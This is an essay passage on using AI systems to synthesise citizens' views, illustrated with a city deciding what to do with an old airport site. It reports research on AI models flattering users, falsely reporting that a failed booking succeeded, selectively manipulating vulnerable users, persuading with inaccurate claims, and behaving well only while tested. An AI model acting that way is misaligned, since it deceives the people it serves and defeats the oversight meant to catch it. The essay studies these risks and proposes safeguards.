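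*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) found a different order in a word-guessing game. On average, 86 per cent of the words guessed in a game were distinct when only people played, 58 per cent when people and AI played together, and 37 per cent when only AI played. Mixed groups were more varied than AI alone in both experiments, but more varied than people alone in only one. The game had a target word, so we would expect players to repeat themselves more as they got closer to it. A city would likewise want its ideas for cleaning the soil to narrow once it knew what the soil contained.

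### Agents that follow the crowd

If AI representatives take part in people's place, they could narrow the discussion by copying one another. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs after seeing how often others had downloaded them.

The experiment used 17 separate "worlds" for each of 13 language models, with 168,480 agents in all. Each agent looked at the titles of 48 new songs, read the lyrics of four and decided which one to recommend. In one world, agents saw nobody else's choices. In eight, they saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the songs in random order. In the other eight, they also saw the number of recommendations, but the most recommended songs were listed first.

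Every model chose differently when it saw the counts than when it chose independently. On average, the difference was about nine times as large as in the human data when songs were in random order, and about four times as large when popular songs were listed first. With popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent world did, for all 13 models. The human crowds in Music Lab tended to drift back towards the songs people liked independently, but the AI crowds were less able to do so.

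The comparison with people is rough, because people in the original experiment heard and downloaded different songs, whereas the agents read lyrics. All the agents in a world also used the same model, though with different personas. Models designed to reason before answering herded much less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list put popular songs first. Better models may therefore reduce the problem.

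A designer can reduce this effect more easily by hiding the counts and shuffling the order until agents have stated their own views. The same precaution would suit people, because Polis showed the most popular statements first in Taiwan's Uber consultation.

### How the loop could widen people's ideas

Repeating the loop could also broaden people's ideas. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* describes an earlier study in which exposure to AI-generated ideas made people's ideas more varied, although no more creative individually. Youngblood and colleagues argue that solutions found by machines can enter human culture and stay there. On this view, the loop could give people starting points they would never have reached alone, which they could then develop in different directions.

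The loop could also pass on what only a few people know, such as the mechanics' warning about the fuel store. Everyone would then mention fuel, so a measure of diversity would probably fall, even though each resident would know more than before. The measures used in the studies of metaphors and stories can't distinguish this convergence from a million people repeating the same empty phrase. To tell them apart, a city would have to check whether new proposals use the shared fact in different ways.

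Outside evidence, such as a soil test, is the other reason for hope, because it doesn't depend on what anyone said in the last round. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with dots shows that people learn from an accurate source. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking could pull a group away from lock-in, as could abilities that an AI gains without learning from people, but they leave open how these would interact with the loop.

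In the lock-in model, though, evidence can come too late. With trust of 0.2, a soil measurement that a resident takes after five trips through the loop would need to be about 32 times as accurate as someone's first measurement to carry the same weight. A laboratory might achieve that accuracy, but its result would still be weighed against a hundred first measurements. People may abandon a shared belief more readily than the model assumes when they see a laboratory report. The safest course is to order the test before the first synthesis goes out.

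### Remedy 1: collect views before showing anything

Dong and Yakura's results directly support this precaution. People who thought of their own metaphor before the AI helped them kept nearly all their variety. Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller benefit. People who wrote a draft for the AI to finish still produced less varied answers than people working alone. So the system should keep residents' original words as well as its tidied version.

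The language people think in may also matter. Non-native English speakers who used the AI in their own language tended to produce more varied metaphors than those who used it in English. The difference was modest, and people chose the language themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, letting residents be interviewed in any language would take little effort.

The main weakness of this remedy is that it works only once, because residents will have seen the first synthesis by the next round. A city could get around this by interviewing a random panel of, say, 1,000 residents in each round before they read the latest version. Some of them would hear about it anyway, especially if local papers were covering the dispute heavily. The panel also can't replace the return step, because people can't object to a plan they haven't seen.

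### Remedy 2: discount the system's own past influence

If the AI knew exactly how much it had influenced each person, it could subtract that influence before pooling their answers. It would then learn only from people's private evidence, and the echo would disappear. Subtracting only part of the influence helps if it brings (N − 1)λ1λ2 below 1. In the example with 100 people and trust of 0.2, the product was 4, so the AI would have to remove more than three quarters of its influence. With the same trust in a city of a million, it would have to remove more than 99.997 per cent, though people would probably trust one another's pooled views less in such a large group.

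The system couldn't learn how much of its own influence to subtract by asking people, because participants in Glickman and Sharot's study misjudged how much the biased program had affected them. Comparing residents who had read the synthesis with a panel who hadn't would give a better estimate. Even with that estimate, the system couldn't subtract influence from a paragraph as it could from a number. In practice, it could record who raised each idea before it appeared in a synthesis and report later support separately.

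Updating slowly is a cruder way to limit the echo. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model a majority and a minority who mostly listen to their own side. Everybody starts with some information and repeatedly averages their belief with those of their contacts and with an AI's output. The AI updates like this:

next output = ρ × last output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs

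Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means slower updating. With ρ = 0.9, the AI's first output still makes up nearly half of its output seven rounds later. With ρ = 0.2, the first output makes up 4 per cent after two rounds.

Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether the AI could bring the final consensus closer to the average of everyone's starting information if its designers didn't know exactly how divided the groups were or how much each group relied on it. They proved that some ways of weighting the groups work across the whole range of conditions they consider, provided the AI updates slowly enough that ρ is above a threshold. Almost no weighting does so when ρ is below it. Slow updating keeps the AI closer to what people believed before it influenced them, which gives some of the benefit of collecting views first.

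But in this model nobody learns anything after the start, so the AI loses nothing by changing its plan slowly. People in a real city learn new things between rounds. If the system had kept nine tenths of its first airport plan in the second round, the apartments might well have stayed on the apron. A better rule would be to change the plan quickly when somebody supplies a new fact and slowly when people merely agree with it.

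Giving the minority extra weight is not a simple substitute. In the same model, if the majority is three times as large as the minority and supplies more than 90 per cent of the AI's training weight, the AI makes the consensus less accurate, and the effect grows as the groups become more divided. But when people rely on the AI only a little, favouring the minority helps only if the groups are moderately divided. It overcorrects if they mix freely and doesn't help if they hardly listen to each other.

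### Remedy 3: keep subgroups partly separate

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one AI for everyone with local AIs that each cover a single topic. Each local AI learns only from the group with first-hand information on its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. With local AIs, learning is better on every topic than with no AI. Replacing them with a single AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

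This is a good argument for letting former airport staff work out what they know about the site before the rest of the city gives its views. But the model assumes that the designer already knows which group knows what. At the airport, nobody running the system knew that two mechanics had the crucial fact, or even that there was one.

Smaller groups also weaken the echo in Qiu and colleagues' model. If the 100 people are divided into five groups of 20, each with its own AI and trust of 0.2 on both sides, (N − 1)λ1λ2 falls from 4 to 0.8, which is below the threshold. But people may trust a synthesis of 20 neighbours more than one of a hundred strangers, and if trust rises to 0.3 on both sides, the figure is 1.8 and every group locks in. The groups would probably still settle on different values, which would give the city a sign that something was wrong that it would not get from a single locked-in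 group.

The groups still eventually have to share what they know. The best time is probably after each has written down its conclusions and reasons.

### Remedy 4: use several different synthesisers

Nguyen and colleagues found that diversity fell less when the AI's answers came from a mixture of models and personas, particularly if people could also discuss ideas with it. How much a mixture helps depends on how different its members are. Suppose the city uses four synthesisers equally often, and two answers from the same synthesiser differ by 0.3 on average. If answers from different synthesisers differ by 0.35 on average, overall diversity rises only from 0.3 with one synthesiser to about 0.34 with four. If they differ by 0.6, it rises to about 0.53.

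Current models may be closer to the first case. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that different models tend to give similar answers to creative tasks, and the three models Dong and Yakura studied, each from a different company, all produced less variety than people did. Telling synthesisers to start from different residents' ideas, or to serve different aims, may therefore help more than using models from different companies.

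Several synthesisers could also strengthen false agreement. In the lock-in model with 100 people and trust of 0.05, a single synthesiser gives a figure of 0.25, safely below the threshold. If five synthesisers each read everyone's answers, and people trust each one as much as they trusted the single one, the figure rises to 1.25 and the group locks in. Residents would see five reports that agreed and take them for independent opinions, although all five came from the same interviews. To avoid this, the city would have to give each synthesiser a different group of residents to learn from, and tell readers whenever two reports drew on the same people.

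## Can people correct a system that argues better than they do?

Telling residents that two reports drew on the same interviews helps only if they can still judge what the reports say. The loop depends on that judgment because it uses people's approval as evidence that a synthesis is good. A capable system can raise approval by revising the synthesis to suit people, but it can also do so by changing what they think.

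### Seventy approvals or eighty-five

Suppose 100 residents read the first airport plan, which puts apartments on the apron, and 55 approve. The system could move the apartments to the old car parks, as several objectors asked, and 70 people would approve because the plan is closer to what they already wanted. Or it could keep the same plan and write a much better case for it, and another 30 people would change their minds, raising approval to 85.

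A council or training program that used only the totals would choose the second text. Even if nobody wanted a manipulative system, training that favours texts scoring above the average, here 77.5, would encourage the persuasive text and discourage the faithful revision, although the revision improved on the original.

The approval total of 85 also doesn't show why 30 people switched. Perhaps they read in the text that engineers had tested the soil and found it clean. If that was true, they had a good reason to switch, but if it was false, the system deceived them.

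### Earlier wishes or later ones?

One could try to fix this by deciding whether approval should depend on the residents' views before they read the text or after.

| | Approve, by their wishes before reading | Approve, by their wishes after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful revision | 70 | 70 |
| Persuasive case for the old plan | 55 | 85 |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical framework for this choice. At any moment a person is in some "cognitive state", θ, which covers beliefs, feelings and preferences. Each state has its own way of scoring what happens, and the AI's actions can change the state as well as the world. An AI that tries to satisfy the person maximises:

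total score = sum, over time, of R_θ(what happens at that time)

Here R_θ is the score that a person in state θ would give. The usual training methods do not specify which θ to use at each step.

In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, the total becomes positive at the third theory, whereas if it counts only his final wishes, the total is positive from the first.

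Counting only Bob's first wishes isn't safe either. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, pulling him back if he begins to have doubts. In the airport case, a system that served only residents' first wishes would gain nothing by telling them about the fuel leak.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a flaw in each. One uses the wishes people would have developed if the AI had never existed, but this leaves out anything valuable they might learn from the AI. Another uses one privileged version of the person as the judge, and Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition in this group. Somebody still has to choose that version, and serving its wishes can have odd results. In their example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so an AI that served his longing would make him miserable.

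Their most cautious target lets the AI influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after, would be at least as satisfied with the result as with the AI doing nothing. This rules out Bob's conversion, but it often rules out everything else too. In a city of a million, somebody would nearly always object at some stage.

No formula can pick the neutral option, because the same numbers can describe good and bad influence. If Bob's conspiracy theories were replaced by a subject he disliked at first and later came to value, the scores could be identical, but many people would want the AI to persist. Telling the two cases apart requires judging what kind of influence is legitimate, and the scores don't contain that information.

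### How well AI persuades people

All this would matter little if AI were bad at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with expert human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

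| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

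The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how much people changed their views.

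A city could therefore easily make its system less persuasive by having it write short messages and wait between them. It could also give residents a document instead of a chatbot. In earlier experiments from 2025, a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Either limit might fail with a much more capable system, which might need only three well-chosen claims to persuade someone.

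*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar gap on questions with a right answer. AI persuaders succeeded in 83 per cent of trials and human persuaders in 65 per cent, although participants started out about 90 per cent confident. The human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for the truth.

The participants in the policy experiments were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and an AI might not be more persuasive than a neighbour they trusted. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but people in the loop are asked to approve a text right after reading it, when the effect is greatest, and then go through another round.

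### What happens to accuracy

In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were associated with changes of mind about as strongly as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when developers tune a model to persuade. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with AI models about 707 political issues. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The Habermas Machine chooses among its drafts in a similar way, but it predicts how people will rank a statement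 rather than how much the statement will change their minds.

On openly available models, this tuning raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. After tuning, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as a leading commercial model from the previous year. So a city could not assume that only the largest AI companies can build a persuasive synthesiser.

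The developers' own training made a larger difference. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers estimated that if someone combined every technique that worked, about 30 per cent of the resulting system's claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent in the experiments.

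However, the falsehoods don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. The false claims probably appear because a model told to produce many facts starts to run out of true ones. If so, a designer could require a source for every claim, which would make the text more accurate but leave it almost as persuasive to residents.

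### Models that learn to please

Training on ratings can also teach a system to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this reached users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thinks weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went with the users' reactions. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. In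 its first statement, which its forum reproduces as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The user trial couldn't reveal the fault because it measured nearly the same thing that the training had rewarded. A city would make the same mistake if it trained its system on approval and then checked the result with an approval poll.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, deliberately produced worse behaviour by training a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a trip. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

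In another setting, the model played a therapist, and only 2 per cent of its users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. It learned to recognise these users from hints that they were gullible or dependent, and gave everyone else sensible advice. In a city of a million, that would be 20,000 people, and the other 980,000 would see nothing wrong. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Having another AI filter the training conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

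The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) supports the underlying explanation with human judges. A model trained to win evaluators' approval learned to persuade them even when it was wrong. Rewarding correctness instead led to more correct answers, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On factual questions, people often couldn't tell that the model was right because its explanations were unconvincing.

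### Changing minds is what deliberation is for

Supporters of AI mediation can reply that a discussion in which nobody changes their mind has usually failed. Tessler and colleagues count it a success that groups using the Habermas Machine ended up less divided. A rule against influencing people would also stop the system from passing on the mechanics' warning, which ought to change the minds of everyone who wants homes on the apron. Even Carroll and colleagues don't want AI to avoid all influence, since people go to a good teacher to be influenced.

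The reply is right, but it means the city needs a way to distinguish informing people from manipulating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing them by how the influence works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if those hold up when people examine them. Manipulation bypasses people's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this definition, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails or happens to leave them better off.

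Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal in each conversation about public policy, finance or health. In one condition, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers counted the manipulative techniques and measured whether people changed their beliefs or committed money.

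The model could manipulate when told to, and it could change people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. The results also differed between countries and subjects. A city therefore couldn't certify a synthesis by searching it for known manipulative techniques, and a test on health advice in India might not apply to a planning dispute in Britain.

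The definition is also hard to apply to a text that presents 37 claims in 15 minutes. Each claim may look like a reason, but nobody can examine them all. The text can also mislead by leaving out the fuel store, even if every sentence in it is true.

A more practical test is whether people keep their new opinions after seeing the synthesis corrected. Some days after residents read it, an independent team could show a random sample of them its errors and omissions, the best case against it, and an account of how the system chose its wording. If 26 of the 30 people who switched to supporting the plan still support it, the text probably gave them reasons they accept. If only six do, they probably switched because of what they didn't know. The team should test people who never switched in the same way, since their first opinions may be no better founded.

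This test works best for factual claims. If the question is whether the apartments should be for sale or for rent, there may be no error to correct, and an argument against the synthesis could itself be manipulative. The team also has to find the errors, which gets harder as the system improves.

### What the operator controls

The system discussed so far learns to persuade because it is rewarded for approval. Its operator, such as a city or a company, could also steer it deliberately. The operator chooses the question, the participants, the model and its instructions, and which of the model's texts people see. It could abuse this control crudely, by inventing residents, or in subtler ways.

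Suppose the mayor wants to sell the airport land. The city can ask residents how to pay for new housing instead of what to do with the site, and advertise the interviews mainly to people on its housing waiting list. It can also choose among the system's drafts. If the system writes five, with predicted approval of 70, 69, 69, 68 and 61 per cent, a faithful system returns the first, while a steered one returns the fourth because it leaves a sale open. Residents see a fluent text that mentions things they said, and 68 per cent of them approve. They can't tell that the choice was steered, because they never see the other four drafts.

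Honest operators have to make the same choices, which makes steering hard to prove even when people suspect it.

Small biases in wording can be enough. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to write or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics and to preserve each author's meaning. The models still shifted the opinions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers then modelled a social network in which people see one another's opinions only after an AI has edited them. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour):

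next opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' edited opinions

edited opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here λ is how stubborn people are, ν is the opinion the AI pulls them towards, and a lower m means a stronger pull. The AI acts like an "invisible neighbor" to everyone, with an opinion that never changes.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, λ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 1. The first edit moves each opinion only from 0.5 to 0.55, which few authors would notice. But people respond to the edited opinions, the AI edits their responses, and the population settles at about 0.64, nearly three times as far from the start as the first edit moved it. A synthesiser also sits between residents and what they learn about one another. The shift follows the AI's bias, so an operator could choose its direction, unlike the unintended lock-in that occurs when a group trusts its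 own views repeated back to it.

An AI can have this effect without a special role. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) finds that agents can influence what a group settles on just by taking part repeatedly. A small proportion of agents sped up agreement without redirecting it, so the paper recommends keeping their numbers low where people should decide their own shared norms. It also warns that, from the outside, a consensus that agents have influenced may look like any other.

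Control can also lie with the company that supplies the model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every side in a dispute uses the same few systems, the companies behind them could sway the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company could therefore steer a city's consultation even if the city's staff were honest.

### Waiting before asking

The simplest check is to ask for approval later. In the persuasion experiments, about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained after several months. If the effect faded as much among the 30 people who switched sides over the airport, about four would still be persuaded and approval would fall from 85 to 59, below the faithful revision's 70. This is only a rough guide, because shifts on a rating scale don't translate directly into votes, but it shows how a delay could reverse the ranking.

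People could also rate a plan after learning how it turned out. *RLHS* (2025) describes a training method in which evaluators see simulated consequences before rating an AI's advice. In three advice-giving tasks and in experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than training on immediate reactions, and users remained satisfied. But the city would need to get its simulations from another source, because a system that writes both the plan and the forecast can make the two agree.

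Waiting for persuasion to fade before making a decision is a much weaker safeguard when the system is far more capable than its auditors. Such a system might persuade people more lastingly, and it would talk to them again in every round. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effect last. Real consequences are a more reliable check because argument can't change them, but they may appear too late. If a system persuades a city to build homes on contaminated soil, the homes will already be built by the time residents fall ill.

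### Keeping some people out of the loop

Comparing people who have read the synthesis with people who haven't could help a city discount the system's echo. It is also a stronger check on persuasion. Suppose the city picks 2,000 people at random. Half read the system's text, and half read a council clerk's plain description of the same plan. If 85 per cent of the first group approve and 55 per cent of the second, the text accounts for about 30 points, give or take four. For the faithful revision, approval would be near 70 per cent in both groups.

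The city could go further and train the system only on the second group's answers. The system could then raise approval only by improving the plan, not by arguing better for it. The clerk could add independently confirmed facts, such as soil test results, so that good reasons still counted.

This check still works if the system is much cleverer than anyone in the city, because nobody has to judge its arguments. The staff only have to draw names at random and count answers. But the system must not choose the names, write the description or reach the second group, and its arguments may still reach that group through neighbours. The check protects only against persuasion. A very capable system could design a plan that looks excellent in a plain description but has a flaw that no clerk would think to mention.

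### Rivals, records and auditors

A second synthesiser could read the same interviews and criticise the first one's text. It might notice the missing fuel store and quote the mechanics' letter, which any resident could then read. A rival remains useful for errors of this kind even when both systems are far beyond human ability, because people need only check the evidence it points to. If the dispute depends on a long argument, though, residents might believe whichever system is more persuasive. Rivals may also share a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies shifted opinions in largely similar directions.

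Publishing the interviews would let residents check whether the system had recorded them correctly and whether the synthesis mentioned their concerns. They could do this themselves however clever the system was. But only software could read all million interviews, so residents would find individual omissions more easily than a general slant. Publication would also expose their private lives. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because they contained personal data and partly because anyone could use conversations labelled with how persuasive they were to train a more persuasive AI. A city that published its interviews with records of how people changed their minds would release the same kind of training material.

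Outside audits have worked on today's systems. X had released the code and instructions for a feature in which its AI model, Grok, explains users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the published version on posts about abortion. Grok supplied supporting context more often for posts against abortion than for posts in favour of it. They traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions. Without the published instructions, they could have measured the slant but would have struggled to find its cause. An operator could publish one set of instructions and run another, so a city's auditors would need access to the system that residents actually use.

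Auditors would also need to include residents the system manipulates in their tests, and then recognise the manipulation. If the system manipulates only 2 per cent of residents, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them, and auditors would need a sample of about 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

That last step fails when the system is far more capable than its auditors. They could miss the mistake in a superb argument, and a system that detected a test could behave well until the test ended. They could still check who had changed the instructions, whether the vote count was right and whether the city had drawn its comparison group at random. They would also need the power to stop a release, which OpenAI's uneasy testers did not have.
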